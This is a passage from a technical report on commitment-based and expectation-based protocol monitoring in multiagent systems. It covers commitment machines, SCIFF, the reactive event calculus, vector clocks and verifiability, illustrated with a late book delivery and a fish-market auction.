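  true,
  paid within 3 days of acceptance)
```

The operator can now go through the record and update both:

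| Day | Event | Seller's commitment | Buyer's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Quote | Conditional on acceptance and payment | – |
| 1 | Acceptance | Conditional on payment by day 4 | Detached: pay by day 4 |
| 3 | Payment | Detached: deliver by day 8 | Satisfied |
| 8 (end) | No delivery | Violated | Satisfied |
| 9 | Delivery | Violated | Satisfied |

The acceptance on day 1 makes half of the seller's condition true, as the prescription does for the pharmacy. The buyer's commitment is detached from the start because it has no condition. The payment on day 3 satisfies the buyer's commitment and makes the other half of the seller's condition true, which sets the delivery deadline at day 8.

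The payment deadline is part of the condition in the seller's commitment. If the buyer had missed it, the seller's commitment would have expired and the seller would have owed nothing, though the buyer would have violated its own commitment. The delivery deadline is part of the result, so the seller violates the commitment by missing it. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, illustrates the same distinction with a discount quote. If the customer does not order and pay within ten days of the quote, the merchant's commitment expires, but if the merchant does not ship within five days of payment, it has violated the commitment.

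The buyer receives the book on day 9, one day late. This delivery does not satisfy the commitment, because "delivered by day 8" can never become true after day 8. If the protocol's designer had specified only "delivered" as the result, the same delivery would have satisfied the commitment, and the buyer would have had no grounds for complaint. The verdict therefore depends on the wording of the specification, which the operator can apply without knowing anything about the seller's program.

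The cause of the delay does not affect the verdict either. Singh gives the example of a trustworthy friend who promises a lift to the airport and does not turn up, perhaps because of an emergency. The friend has still violated the commitment, even if the excuse is good. Likewise, the operator can record the seller's violation first and consider excuses only when deciding on a penalty.

The buyer receives compensation for the delay only if the protocol provides for it. Singh provides for it with a compensation commitment whose condition is that the merchant has violated another commitment, the discount quote. In the book purchase, such a commitment would be detached at the end of day 8, when the seller's violation makes its condition true. The late parcel would then matter only to the extent that the compensation depended on the length of the delay. The buyer could also have prevented the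 violation by releasing the seller before the deadline passed, perhaps in exchange for a new date and a lower price.

### Commitment machines

A traditional protocol lists the permitted sequences of messages. Yolum and Singh, in *Commitment Machines*, proposed specifying what the messages mean and deriving the permitted sequences from those meanings. Their example is a simplified version of NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods. In the standard sequence, the customer asks for a quote, the merchant sends one, and the customer accepts. The merchant then sends the goods in encrypted form, the customer sends a payment order, and the merchant sends a receipt that lets the customer decrypt the goods.

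A commitment machine has three parts. There is a set of states, each described by the facts that hold and the commitments in force; a set of actions, each with its effect; and a set of states in which the interaction may end. It needs no list of transitions and no fixed starting state. To find out where an action leads, an agent adds the effect of the action to the current state and draws the logical consequences. Three rules govern the commitments:

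- When the result of an unconditional commitment comes true, the commitment ends.
- When the condition of a conditional commitment comes true, an unconditional commitment to the result replaces it.
- When the result of a conditional commitment comes true before its condition, the commitment ends and nothing replaces it.

In NetBill, an acceptance commits the customer to paying if the goods arrive. A quote commits the merchant to sending the goods if the customer accepts and to sending a receipt if the customer pays. These meanings allow several sequences besides the standard one. For example, a merchant can send an unrequested quote as an advertisement, and a customer who trusts the merchant can accept without asking for a price.

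Yolum and Singh describe a run in which the merchant starts by sending the goods, as software companies do with trial versions. This also commits the merchant to sending a receipt if the customer pays. The customer then pays, so the merchant owes the receipt unconditionally. When the merchant sends it, no unconditional commitment remains open, and the run is complete. An unconditional commitment still open at the end would have been evidence that its debtor had not complied. A merchant that delivers first risks that the customer will stop after receiving the goods, which would violate nothing because the customer never promised to pay.

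The original rules did not protect a customer who paid first. In *Enhancing Commitment Machines*, Winikoff, Liu and Harland considered a customer who receives a quote and pays immediately instead of sending an acceptance. The merchant now owes a receipt, but it has promised the goods only in return for a *promise* to pay, which the customer never made. The merchant can therefore send the receipt, keep the money and the goods, and end the interaction in an approved final state. An observer applying these rules would find the merchant fully compliant.

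Winikoff and colleagues also found that the order of two messages could change the outcome for no good reason. A customer who accepted before receiving the goods owed the money, but one who accepted afterwards owed nothing. Their revised rules fix both problems. An agent that has already paid counts as having promised to pay, and a new conditional commitment becomes unconditional at once if its condition already holds. They also recommend that designers label undesirable final states, such as one in which the customer has paid but not received the goods, and check whether any run can reach them, rather than checking only that a good outcome is possible.

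With these repairs, a run can be legal whether payment or delivery comes first, and each party's remaining duties follow from what has already happened. Likewise, in the book purchase, the seller could have sent the book on day 2, before the payment, and the buyer would still have owed $12 by day 4.

In *Implementing Commitment-Based Interactions*, Winikoff turned such machines into working agents. Each action becomes two plans. The sender uses one to perform the action and report it to the other agent, and the receiver uses the other to update its own record. Winikoff ran NetBill agents that chose at random among their available actions. If the agents had to take turns, they could get stuck. For example, after the merchant had sent the goods and the customer had accepted, the only action left was the customer's payment, but it was the merchant's turn.

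Winikoff therefore let the agents act at any time and proved that this is safe under certain conditions. An action is monotonic if it does not directly delete any fact or commitment. If all the available actions are monotonic in every state where more than one agent can act, all agents end up with the same record once they have processed all messages, in whatever order. The proof also assumes that each agent's messages arrive in the order it sent them and that no action requires something to be false before an agent may perform it.

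Cancelling and releasing both delete commitments, so the theorem does not cover a state in which the seller may cancel while the buyer may pay. If the two messages cross, the buyer may record that the payment was made while the offer stood, while the seller records that it was made after the offer had lapsed. *Tosca* (2017) explains that agents observing messages in incompatible orders can reach incompatible conclusions about which commitments hold between them.

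Yolum and Singh show how to compile a commitment machine into an ordinary finite-state machine, which an agent can follow without reasoning logically or representing commitments. Singh's *Formalizing Communication Protocols for Multiagent Systems* later generalised commitment machines to protocols that never end. In such protocols, an observer cannot wait for a final state to see which commitments are still open, so deadlines become more important.

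### When order matters

The freedom to act in any order is also the main weakness of commitments. Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio (2011), in *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations*, point out that many real rules concern order. An insurance company may reimburse a patient for a medical procedure only if the patient obtained approval first. If the company's commitment has the condition "approved and treated", it is detached even when the approval comes a week after the operation. In a democratic assembly, a member may not speak before being given the floor, and no promise to anyone captures that rule naturally. Singh had already accepted part of this point in 1999, noting that a bidder should not bid before the item has been advertised, because until then the content of the bid is not fully defined.

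Going back to listing the permitted sequences would give up the flexibility that commitments were meant to provide. Marengo and colleagues instead add a second layer to the protocol, in an approach known as 2CL. Following Searle, they separate constitutive rules, which define what an action counts as, from regulative rules, which restrict how the interaction should proceed. The constitutive layer defines each action by its effects on facts and commitments, as before. The regulative layer consists of constraints in temporal logic, for example that the fact *paid* must become true before the fact *sent*.

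The constraints apply to facts rather than actions, which makes them easier to maintain. Suppose a shop that takes only cash has the rule "*paid* before *sent*" and then starts accepting credit cards. The designer adds an action for card payment with the effect *paid*, and the old rule still applies. Marengo and colleagues also tried the approach on a larger case, the European Union's directive on markets in financial instruments, which regulates how banks and financial intermediaries deal with investors.

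Earlier commitment protocols could impose an order through preconditions. In the 2002 version of NetBill, a payment took effect only if the goods had already arrived. Marengo and colleagues object that this hides the rule inside the definition of an action, where it is hard to find and change, and that agents can't choose to break it. Winikoff and colleagues had already found that a customer could still pay early, but the protocol's record would show no payment, even though the customer's card details might already have gone out. An explicit constraint lets the observer record the early payment and report that it broke a rule.

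A constraint on its own does not identify who broke it. Suppose a physician's referral must come before a surgeon's procedure, and the surgeon operates without one. The physician may have been responsible for acting first, or the surgeon for waiting. To settle this, Marengo and colleagues allow the order itself to be the result of a commitment:

```
C(surgeon, insurer, true, referral before procedure)
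```

Now the surgeon is the debtor and is liable if the order is wrong. But this commitment requires both events, and the surgeon cannot write the referral. Marengo and colleagues call a commitment safe only if the debtor has enough control over the outcome, through its own actions and through commitments that others have made to it. The surgeon should first obtain the physician's commitment to make the referral. If the physician then does not make the referral, the surgeon may still be liable to the insurer, but the record also shows that the physician violated a commitment to the surgeon.

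The objection about order is therefore correct for protocols that consist only of commitments, but designers can address it without asking about anyone's beliefs or intentions. Later systems have kept commitments separate from rules about order. *Tosca* distinguishes the specification of commitments from constraints on the operation of a protocol, and *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) combines a language for commitments with a separate one for protocols and with Jason, a programming language for agents. Checking the order of two events requires more from the observer than checking that both happened. If the bank's record puts the payment at noon and the courier's record puts the dispatch at five to twelve, the operator has to know whether the two clocks agree before it can decide whether anyone violated "*paid* before *sent*".

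## Expectations: checking a record of events against rules

A designer can state the insurance company's rule about prior approval as "if a treatment happened, an approval should have happened before it", which names no debtor or creditor. SCIFF is a language for such rules and a procedure that checks a record of events against them. Researchers in Bologna and Ferrara developed it within SOCS, a European research project on societies of agents. Chesani's *Specification, Execution and Verification of Interaction Protocols* (2007) describes the language, the procedure and SOCS-SI, a monitoring tool built on both.

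### Events, expectations and rules

SCIFF has one kind of statement for what happened and two for what should:

```
H(event, time)     the event happened at this time
E(event, time)     the event should happen at some such time
EN(event, time)    the event should not happen at any such time
```

An event can be anything the designer chooses to record, such as a message, a change to a database or a bank clerk handing over cash. Times are whole numbers, but in E and EN the time can also be a variable with limits. A single matching event within those limits fulfils an E or violates an EN.

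The rules are called integrity constraints. The body of a constraint usually lists events that happened, and its head lists the expectations that follow, sometimes with alternatives. In one of Chesani's examples, Alice asks Bob for his phone number. The first constraint requires Bob either to give the number or to refuse within ten time units. If he gives the number, the second constraint forbids him to refuse at any time in the same conversation. The ten-unit deadline is in a separate knowledge base, so a designer can change it without editing the constraints.

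The book purchase needs two constraints, and a third is added here to show a prohibition. S is the seller, B the buyer, and N an order number that distinguishes this purchase from others between the same agents:

```
Rule 1:  H(quote(S, B, Item, Price, N), Tq) ∧ H(accept(B, S, N), Ta) ∧ Tq ≤ Ta
         →  E(pay(B, S, Price, N), Tp) ∧ Ta ≤ Tp ∧ Tp ≤ Ta + 3

Rule 2:  H(quote(S, B, Item, Price, N), Tq) ∧ H(accept(B, S, N), Ta)
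         ∧ H(pay(B, S, Price, N), Tp) ∧ Tq ≤ Ta ∧ Ta ≤ Tp ∧ Tp ≤ Ta + 3
         →  E(deliver(S, B, Item, N), Td) ∧ Td ≤ Tp + 5

Rule 3:  H(accept(B, S, N), Ta)
         →  EN(withdraw(S, B, N), Tw) ∧ Tw > Ta
```

Rule 2 applies only if the buyer paid on time, just as the seller's commitment would have expired if the payment had been late. The rule sets no earliest date for delivery, and an expectation can concern the past. If the seller had sent the book on day 2, that delivery would have fulfilled the expectation as soon as the payment on day 3 created it. Rule 3 stops the seller from withdrawing a quote that the buyer has accepted.

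### Expectations as hypotheses

SCIFF generates expectations by abduction, which is reasoning from observations to hypotheses that would explain them. For example, a physician who sees a symptom considers the diseases that could cause it and then looks for further evidence. *Abduction with Hypotheses Confirmation*, by Alberti, Gavanelli and colleagues, extends this reasoning to events that have not happened yet. In its medical example, one possible diagnosis includes the expectation that the patient's temperature will be high. If the temperature turns out to be low, the checker drops that diagnosis and keeps another.

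When SCIFF checks a protocol, the hypotheses are the expectations themselves. Slightly simplified, a finished history complies if there is some set of expectations that meets three conditions:

```
Rules:        knowledge base ∪ history ∪ expectations  ⊨  integrity constraints
Consistency:  no event is in both an E and an EN
Fulfilment:   E(p) in the set   ⇒  H(p) in the history
              EN(p) in the set  ⇒  H(p) not in the history
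```

When a rule offers alternatives, a history complies if it fulfils at least one of the possible sets of expectations. After Alice's question, the checker follows two branches, one with the expectation that Bob will give the number and one with the expectation that he will refuse. If Bob refuses in time, the first branch fails but the second succeeds, so the history complies. The checker can report a violation only once every branch has failed.

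The book purchase has no alternatives. The checker processes its events as follows:

| Day | Event | Pending | Fulfilled | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Quote | – | – | – |
| 1 | Acceptance | Payment by day 4; no withdrawal | – | – |
| 3 | Payment | Delivery by day 8; no withdrawal | Payment | – |
| 9 | Delivery | No withdrawal | Payment | Delivery by day 8 |
| Later | End of the record | – | Payment; no withdrawal | Delivery by day 8 |

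The quote alone produces no expectation, because every rule also needs an acceptance. The acceptance triggers rules 1 and 3, and the payment triggers rule 2. The delivery on day 9 does not match the expectation of a delivery by day 8.

The seller missed the deadline at the end of day 8, but the checker reports the violation on day 9 because it infers the time from the events it receives. The late parcel is its evidence that day 8 is over. If the parcel had been lost and nothing else had happened, the expectation would have stayed pending. SOCS-SI avoids this by also getting the current time from the agents' platform, so it would detect the violation once the clock read day 9, even if no parcel arrived.

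### Missing events and unexpected events

Suppose the log stops on day 3, just after the payment. Whether the seller is in violation depends on whether more events can arrive. Chesani calls a history open if they can, and closed otherwise. In an open history, the delivery is still pending. Closing the history turns every unmatched E into a violation and every unmatched EN into a fulfilled expectation, so closing it on day 3 would put the seller in violation with five days left to deliver. An operator should therefore close a history only when the interaction is over and the log is complete. A prohibited event is a violation in either case, because no later event can undo it.

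Designers must also choose how to treat events that no rule mentions. Suppose the seller asks for another $2 for postage on day 5. An open interaction model allows anything not forbidden, so this message violates nothing, whereas a closed model treats anything the protocol does not provide for as a violation. The internet's Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) is closed, and most implementations reset the connection when an unexpected message arrives. Web-service software often discards such messages instead. SCIFF uses the open model, on the grounds that closed protocols may be too rigid for agents.

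The book rules would need additions to work with a closed model. No rule creates an expectation of a quote or an acceptance, so a strict checker would reject the purchase at its first message. The designer would have to list the messages an agent may send unprompted.

Open and closed models are easy to confuse, and Chesani mixes them up in one example. A shop must not sell to customers from banned countries. When a customer from one of them orders a device, the checker generates an expectation that the shop will reject the order. The shop accepts it instead, and Chesani says the checker detects a violation immediately because no rule made the acceptance expected. That reasoning applies only to a closed model. In an open model, the acceptance violates nothing, and the only possible violation is the missing rejection. The rule sets no deadline for the rejection, so the checker can't detect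 that violation until the history closes. The shop could even satisfy the rule by selling the device and sending a rejection afterwards. To detect the sale itself, the designer should add an EN that forbids accepting orders from banned countries.

### What the proofs guarantee

Alberti, Chesani and colleagues (2008), in *Verifiable agent interaction in abductive logic programming*, present soundness, completeness and termination results for SCIFF. Soundness means that any history the procedure finds compliant meets the formal definition of compliance. Completeness means that the procedure has a successful derivation for every history that meets the definition, so an operator can also rely on a verdict of violation after a full search. Both results have versions for open and closed histories, and both require the rules to respect certain restrictions on variables.

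Further conditions ensure that the check of any finite history terminates. The rules must be acyclic, which roughly means that expectations cannot keep generating further expectations. "If a payment happened, expect another in 30 days" is harmless, because each recorded payment produces one expectation, but "If a payment *is expected*, expect another 30 days later" would produce expectations endlessly. The software that solves the constraints on times and other variables must also terminate. Chesani adds that if the history grows during the check, the checker must finish processing each event before taking the next and, once the history is closed, must first deal with conditions about events that did not happen.

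None of this sets a limit on how long the check takes.

### Tests and uses of SOCS-SI

SOCS-SI collects events from an agent platform, a file or e-mail, passes them to SCIFF and displays the pending, fulfilled and violated expectations for each agent. It also shows the tree of branches that SCIFF has explored and labels each failed branch with the reason it failed. Chesani tested both programs on a PC with a 2 GHz Pentium IV processor and 512 MB of memory. The absolute times are now out of date, but the way they grew shows what makes checking slow.

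Chesani first tested how running time grew with the length of the history, using a protocol in which each question needed an answer. SCIFF alone took 0.76 seconds for 100 messages, 12.16 seconds for 1,000 and 259 seconds for 5,000. For the longer histories, doubling the number of messages roughly quadrupled the time. With the SOCS-SI interface, 400 messages took 82 seconds, compared with 3 for SCIFF alone, and the test with 1,000 could not finish, mainly because of hardware limits.

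The next test kept the history short and gave the rule more alternative answers, arranged so that SCIFF had to try all of them. SCIFF took 0.92 seconds with 100 alternatives and 112 seconds with 1,000. With 500 alternatives, SOCS-SI took 71 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for SCIFF alone.

The third test used a realistic protocol, an auction in which suppliers bid to provide combinations of goods. The auctioneer opens the auction, each supplier bids, and the auctioneer closes the auction and tells each bidder whether it won or lost. That makes four messages per bidder. In the violating runs, the auctioneer failed to notify one bidder. Chesani compared two setups:

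| Bidders | Compliant run, setup A | Compliant run, setup B | Violating run, setup A | Violating run, setup B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | – | 7 s | 0 s |
| 4 | – | – | 55 s | 0 s |
| 5 | 1 s | 1 s | Stopped after several minutes | 0 s |
| 50 | 21 s | 30 s | Not run | 26 s |

In setup A, the rule has two alternatives, an expectation of "win" and an expectation of "lose". Setup B has a single expectation with a variable that can take either value, which means the same thing but creates no extra branch. In a compliant run, setup A happens to find a successful branch straight away. To establish a violation, it has to rule out every combination of branches, and five bidders were too many. Setup B also used a version of SCIFF that skips some unnecessary branches when it matches events with expectations, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewriting the rule. It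 does show that a tool that runs fast on compliant histories can still fail when a history contains a violation.

The most practical use Chesani reports was for a telecommunications provider whose server had trouble with mobile phones that repeated their opening TCP message too quickly. The TCP standard lets a device repeat this message if no answer comes, but sets no minimum wait. The researchers wrote the opening exchange as two constraints and added a third that used an EN to forbid repeating the message within 1,000 milliseconds. They then checked the logs against these constraints and identified the phones responsible. The provider's engineers had already suspected the cause, but the check gave them proof and helped them set a minimum interval.

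Chesani and colleagues in Bologna also encoded a hospital guideline for infectious patients in about 20 constraints, one of which requires a physician to examine a new arrival within six hours. Another prototype followed students as they learned to use a word processor. Students had to close the program after printing, and the rule allowed seven ways to close it. Pending expectations were useful here because the tutor could show them to a student who was stuck.

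### Keeping a state or keeping rules

Advocates of commitments and advocates of expectations compared the two approaches on the same e-commerce protocol in *Modelling interactions via commitments and expectations* (Torroni, Yolum and colleagues, 2009). They call the commitment approach state-oriented and the expectation approach rule-oriented.

On day 5 of the book purchase, the two approaches look almost the same. One records a detached commitment to deliver by day 8, and the other a pending expectation of delivery by day 8. The difference appears if the buyer decides to let the seller off. Releasing a debtor is a standard operation on commitments, so the buyer only needs to send the message. An expectation has no such operations. The designer has to foresee the release and write it into rule 2 as an alternative:

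```
→  E(deliver(S, B, Item, N), Td) ∧ Td ≤ Tp + 5
∨  E(release(B, S, N), Tr) ∧ Tr ≤ Tp + 5
```

Delegation and assignment would need further alternatives, and every rule that creates a duty would need its own set.

Expectations handle rules about order better than commitments on their own, which handle them badly. In Chesani's auction, a bid produces the expectation that the auctioneer opened the auction earlier. That one constraint covers Singh's case of a bidder who bids before the item has been advertised.

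A violated expectation does not identify who is at fault. If someone bids in an auction that never opened, the violated expectation concerns a message from the auctioneer, even though the bidder acted too soon. Chesani notes that an expectation has no debtor or creditor and that its fulfilment need not depend on a particular agent, and considers expectations more general for this reason. This generality suits the hospital rule, which any physician can fulfil. If no physician comes, however, the record shows that the hospital broke its guideline but not which member of staff was at fault. A commitment would have a specified debtor from the start. Commitments are therefore the better basis for the marketplace operator, who has to decide who pays compensation, with expectation rules added where order matters.

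### Tracking commitments inside SCIFF

A designer can have both, because SCIFF's rules are general enough to describe how commitments change. *Commitment Tracking via the Reactive Event Calculus* (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2009) describes these changes with the event calculus, a logic in which events start and end properties that hold over time. Yolum and Singh had already expressed commitments in it. For instance, the payment on day 3 starts the property "the seller owes delivery", and the delivery ends it.

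The standard event calculus is slow for monitoring, because each query after a new event restarts the reasoning from the beginning. An earlier variant stored the intervals during which each property held and updated them as events arrived, but it needed a special-purpose algorithm. The reactive event calculus gets the same effect from a few SCIFF rules. In simplified form, with "declip" for the start of a property F and "clip" for its end, they are:

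```
an event at T starts F, which does not yet hold  →  H(declip(F), T)
H(declip(F), Ts)          →  interval(F, Ts, Te) ∧ Te > Ts
interval(F, Ts, Te)       →  E(declip(F), Ts) ∧ E(clip(F), Te)
                             ∧ EN(any clip or declip of F in between)
an event at T ends F      →  H(clip(F), T)
```

SCIFF hypothesises the interval by abduction, with a known start and a variable end, Te. The property holds while the expected ending event is pending. When that event arrives, it fulfils the expectation and fixes Te. The monitor can therefore keep the state of all commitments up to date without recomputing the past.

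Chesani and colleagues demonstrate this with a service contract for a printer. The supplier must send a technician within three days of a breakdown, and owes $10 for each day of delay. The printer breaks on day 12, which creates a commitment with a deadline of day 15. A clock signal on day 16 shows that the deadline has passed, and the monitor marks the commitment as partially violated. The technician comes on day 19, which discharges the repair commitment and creates a new one to pay a $40 penalty.

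In the earlier version of the late-book example, a missed deadline was final. Here the duty to repair continues after the deadline, which Chesani and colleagues describe as an arbitrary choice that a designer could change by adding one rule. The example also shows that the soundness proofs don't guard against mistakes in the rules, because a sound monitor applies them as written. The printed penalty rule subtracts the day of the repair from the deadline, 15 − 19, and multiplies by ten, which gives a penalty of minus $40.

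Three years later, in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, the same group (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2012) conceded that commitments had yet to appear in concrete applications. They blamed formalisms that could not handle data or deadlines well, and a lack of monitoring tools faithful to the theory. They used a car-rental contract to show what a realistic commitment needs. The fee depends on the type of car and the number of days, so nobody can fix it before the customer signs. Anyone may pay it on the customer's behalf, so the debtor need not be the agent that acts. Their extended formalism supported such terms, and they released the monitor publicly as a package called jREC.

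The most useful result in the 2009 paper for an operator who intends to charge penalties is irrevocability, which means that a new event never changes what the monitor has already established about the past. The theorem requires that the rules do not let today's events affect yesterday's commitments, and that events reach the monitor in the order they happened. If the courier had delivered the book on day 8 but its report had reached the marketplace on day 10, after a clock signal on day 9, the monitor would already have recorded a violation that never took place.

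## Which observers can detect a violation and say who is responsible

The monitor recorded a false violation because the courier knew of the delivery before the marketplace did. Such differences are normal in a distributed system, where each agent sees only the messages it sends and receives. So far, this report has assumed that the operator has a single list of events in the right order. To get one, a marketplace would have to route every message through a central server and give up many of the advantages of distribution. Otherwise, each agent has its own history, and one may be able to prove a violation that another cannot see.

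### When messages cross

Agents can disagree about what they owe each other even if none of them is at fault. In an example from *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009), a seller, Bookie, cancels the offer of a $12 book while Alice's payment is on its way. Alice concludes that Bookie owes her the book, while Bookie concludes that the payment came too late.

Chopra and Singh find no fundamental reason to prefer either view, so the protocol has to specify whether payment or cancellation takes priority. If payment takes priority, Bookie must commit to the delivery again when the payment arrives. If cancellation does, Alice must release Bookie when she receives the cancellation. Agents must also report events the other side may have missed. A creditor tells the debtor when a commitment's condition has been met, and a debtor tells the creditor when the promised result has been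 achieved.

Chopra and Singh prove that these rules, together with some on repeated and withdrawn offers, keep the agents aligned. Once no messages are in transit and the agents have sent all required notices, the debtor infers every commitment that the creditor infers. The proof assumes that the network loses no messages and delivers each sender's messages to a given recipient in the order they were sent.

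A priority rule also creates an opportunity to cheat. If payment has priority, Alice could receive the cancellation, pay anyway and claim that the messages crossed. Chopra and Singh leave this problem aside. To settle such a dispute, an observer needs evidence of what Alice had received by the time she paid, which a vector clock can provide.

### Vector clocks in the fish market

Vector clocks build on an idea from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who ordered events by how information could flow between them rather than by clock time. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) explains that information travels between processes no faster than their messages. If no chain of messages and local steps leads from one event to another, the first cannot have caused the second.

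Venkatraman and Singh, in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (1999), used vector clocks to let agents check each other's compliance. Their example is a fish market with one auctioneer and two bidders, B1 and B2. The auctioneer offers a bucket of fish at a price, and each bidder calls Yes or No, with silence counting as No. If only one bidder calls Yes, that bidder gets the fish. If neither does, the auctioneer lowers the price, and if both do, the auctioneer raises it.

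Each agent keeps a list of three numbers, for the auctioneer, B1 and B2, all starting at zero. Whenever it sends or receives a message, it adds one to its own number. It attaches the whole list to every message it sends. An agent that receives a message also raises any other number in its list that is lower than the one in the message. In Venkatraman and Singh's sample run, the messages up to the sale are:

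| Message | Sender and recipient | Content | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | Auctioneer to B1 | Price 50 | [1,0,0] |
| m2 | Auctioneer to B2 | Price 50 | [2,0,0] |
| m3 | B1 to auctioneer | No | [1,2,0] |
| m4 | B2 to auctioneer | No | [2,0,2] |
| m5 | Auctioneer to B1 | Price 40 | [5,2,2] |
| m6 | Auctioneer to B2 | Price 40 | [6,2,2] |
| m7 | B1 to auctioneer | Yes | [5,4,2] |

B1's list is [1,1,0] when m1 arrives and [1,2,0] when B1 replies. The auctioneer's list is [4,2,2] after both refusals, so the next announcement carries [5,2,2]. After m7, the auctioneer hands over the fish and B1 pays.

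One timestamp is later than another if it is higher in at least one place and lower in none. By this rule, m5 is later than m3, so B1's refusal could have reached the auctioneer in time to influence the new price, but the timestamps don't show whether it did. Neither refusal is later than the other, because m3 is higher in the second place and m4 is higher in the first and third. In the dispute over Bookie's offer, the timestamp on Alice's payment would show whether she had received the cancellation before she paid.

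Each agent builds a local model from the messages it has sent and received, ordered by timestamp, and checks whether it satisfies the protocol's rules. The auctioneer's model contains all seven messages, but B1's contains only m1, m3, m5 and m7. B1 can tell from the last number in m5 that B2 has received and sent something, but not what B2 replied.

### Who can convict whom

In this protocol, an announcement commits the auctioneer to selling at the stated price if exactly one bidder calls Yes, and a Yes commits the bidder to paying if the fish arrives. Venkatraman and Singh attach a message pattern to each operation on a commitment, so that the creditor always learns of the operation. Most operations need one message between debtor and creditor. A debtor that delegates a commitment must tell both the creditor and the new debtor. A creditor that assigns one must tell both the debtor and the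 new creditor. If the debtor sends a delivery to the old creditor before receiving this notice, the old creditor forwards it to the new one.

Theorem 1 follows from these patterns. It says that the creditor of a commitment sees both the message that creates it and the message that resolves it. Theorem 4 concerns verdicts. If an agent sees all the commitments that a rule mentions, its local model gives the same verdict on that rule as a global model of the whole run would. Theorem 5 extends this to a group of agents that combine their observations. (The patterns also put the creation and final resolution of a commitment on a single causal path, so a checker does not have to try every possible order of unrelated messages.)

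The auctioneer can therefore detect when a bidder backs out. If B1 calls Yes, receives the fish and never pays, the auctioneer is the creditor of the broken commitment and has seen everything relevant to it.

B1 is in a weaker position. Suppose B1 calls Yes at 40, no fish arrives, and the auctioneer announces a price of 45. This is correct if B2 also called Yes, because two bids release the auctioneer from the offer, but if B2 called No, the auctioneer owed B1 the fish. The release depends on B2's commitment to pay, whose creditor is the auctioneer, so Theorem 4 does not help B1 tell whether the release occurred. The timestamps do not help either, because the announcement that reaches B1 after B2's reply carries [9,4,4] whether B2 called Yes or No.

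Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses the same kind of definition of knowledge for observers that Wooldridge used for programs. An observer knows that a fault has occurred if it occurred in every possible run that looks the same to that observer. B1 cannot tell a run with a violation from one without, so a monitor that relied on B1's observations would have to report an inconclusive verdict.

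If B2 had said nothing, B1 could prove the violation alone. The new announcement would carry [8,4,2], with the same last number as in m5. B1 could then conclude that the auctioneer had heard nothing from B2 since the previous round, and so had not received a second Yes.

In the other cases, the two bidders can pool their evidence. If B2's log contains a No at 40, their combined model includes every bid, and they can tell from it that the auctioneer owed B1 the fish. In a traditional fish market, where everyone shouts, anyone within earshot can build this model without asking. Over private channels, B1 depends on B2 to share its log and to do so accurately.

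### Lost messages and forged clocks

Venkatraman and Singh assume that the network delivers every message and that agents are not malicious and do not forge timestamps. They also place a proxy between each agent and the rest of the system to enforce basic coordination rules, such as turn-taking.

Theorem 1 fails without reliable delivery because the message that resolves a commitment may never reach the creditor. If the network loses B1's payment, the auctioneer's record is the same as if B1 had never paid, so an auctioneer relying on that record would wrongly accuse B1.

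Forged timestamps can hide a violation. After B2's silence, a dishonest auctioneer could write [9,4,4] on its announcement instead of [8,4,2], and B1 would think that B2 had replied. *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases* (2020) describes another trick, in which a faulty participant sends two different messages with the same timestamp. The other participants compare timestamps, find them equal, and wrongly conclude that they have seen the same messages.

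Signatures prevent some of this. *Building a Verifiable Logical Clock for P2P Networks* (2024) considers a scheme in which a dishonest process can alter only its own number. The auctioneer then could not raise B2's number without a message from B2. But a dishonest process can still keep two separate clocks, which violates the assumption in vector clocks that each process handles its events one at a time.

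Signatures do not solve the problem in general. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) cites a result that no algorithm using the classical means of communication can detect causal order in a message-passing system when some participants may behave arbitrarily and messages may take any length of time. An agent can no longer rely on a single chain of messages even to establish that an event happened, because a liar may be part of the chain. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) shows that the agent must instead find a more complicated pattern, called a multipede.

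However, proving who sent what may be enough to assign blame. In PeerReview, an accountability system for distributed computing, nodes sign all their messages into tamper-evident logs, and other nodes audit the logs as witnesses. According to *AUDITA* (2026), PeerReview guarantees that the evidence ties every detected fault irrefutably to a faulty node, and that a correct node can always defend itself against a false accusation. If B2 called Yes but later told B1 that it had called No, the auctioneer could produce the signed Yes. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking agents' actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds.

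### The shopkeeper and the courier

An honest debtor may not be able to see that it has kept its own commitment. *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2015) compares two ways of buying from a shop. When the client pays at the counter and takes the goods home, both sides see the payment and the handover. When a courier delivers the goods, the client sees the delivery and knows that the shopkeeper has kept the commitment, but the shopkeeper doesn't see the delivery and so doesn't know this.

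Whether compliance can be verified therefore depends on what Baldoni and colleagues call a social context, which is a set of events, the commitments they affect and the parties involved, some or all of whom can observe each event. They call a protocol strictly verifiable in a context if the parties can observe every event that detaches or satisfies a commitment. The shopkeeper and the client both see the offer and payment between them, and the courier and the client both see the delivery. When these two interactions are combined into one purchase, the shopkeeper cannot see the delivery that satisfies its commitment. Baldoni and colleagues prove that a protocol can fail to be verifiable even when each of its parts is verifiable on its own.

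The remedy is a message in which the courier claims to have delivered the goods, as a parcel-tracking service does. The claim creates a dialectical commitment, which makes the courier answerable for the claim's truth. The parties also adopt a rule called social recognition, under which such a claim updates the other commitments as if everyone had seen the event. An algorithm adds such a claim for every relevant event that some party cannot observe, as long as another party can.

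The result is weak verifiability, which requires the creditor to accept that the debtor has satisfied the commitment, and the debtor to accept that the condition has come true. A party accepts an event if it has seen the event or has a claim from someone it trusts. Baldoni and colleagues say that the courier's claim makes the home delivery weakly verifiable. Read literally, their definition was already met without the claim, because the client, as creditor, sees the delivery and the shopkeeper, as debtor, sees the payment. The claim does help the shopkeeper, who would otherwise have no evidence against a client who denied receiving the parcel.

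The remedy also changes what a verdict means, because under social recognition a courier's false claim of delivery marks the shopkeeper's commitment as satisfied even though the client has received nothing. The courier has then violated its commitment to the truth of the claim. The client knows this, but an outside operator has only the client's word against the courier's. If a courier had brought the late book and claimed delivery on day 8, while the buyer reported day 9, the operator would have to decide whom to trust before judging the seller.

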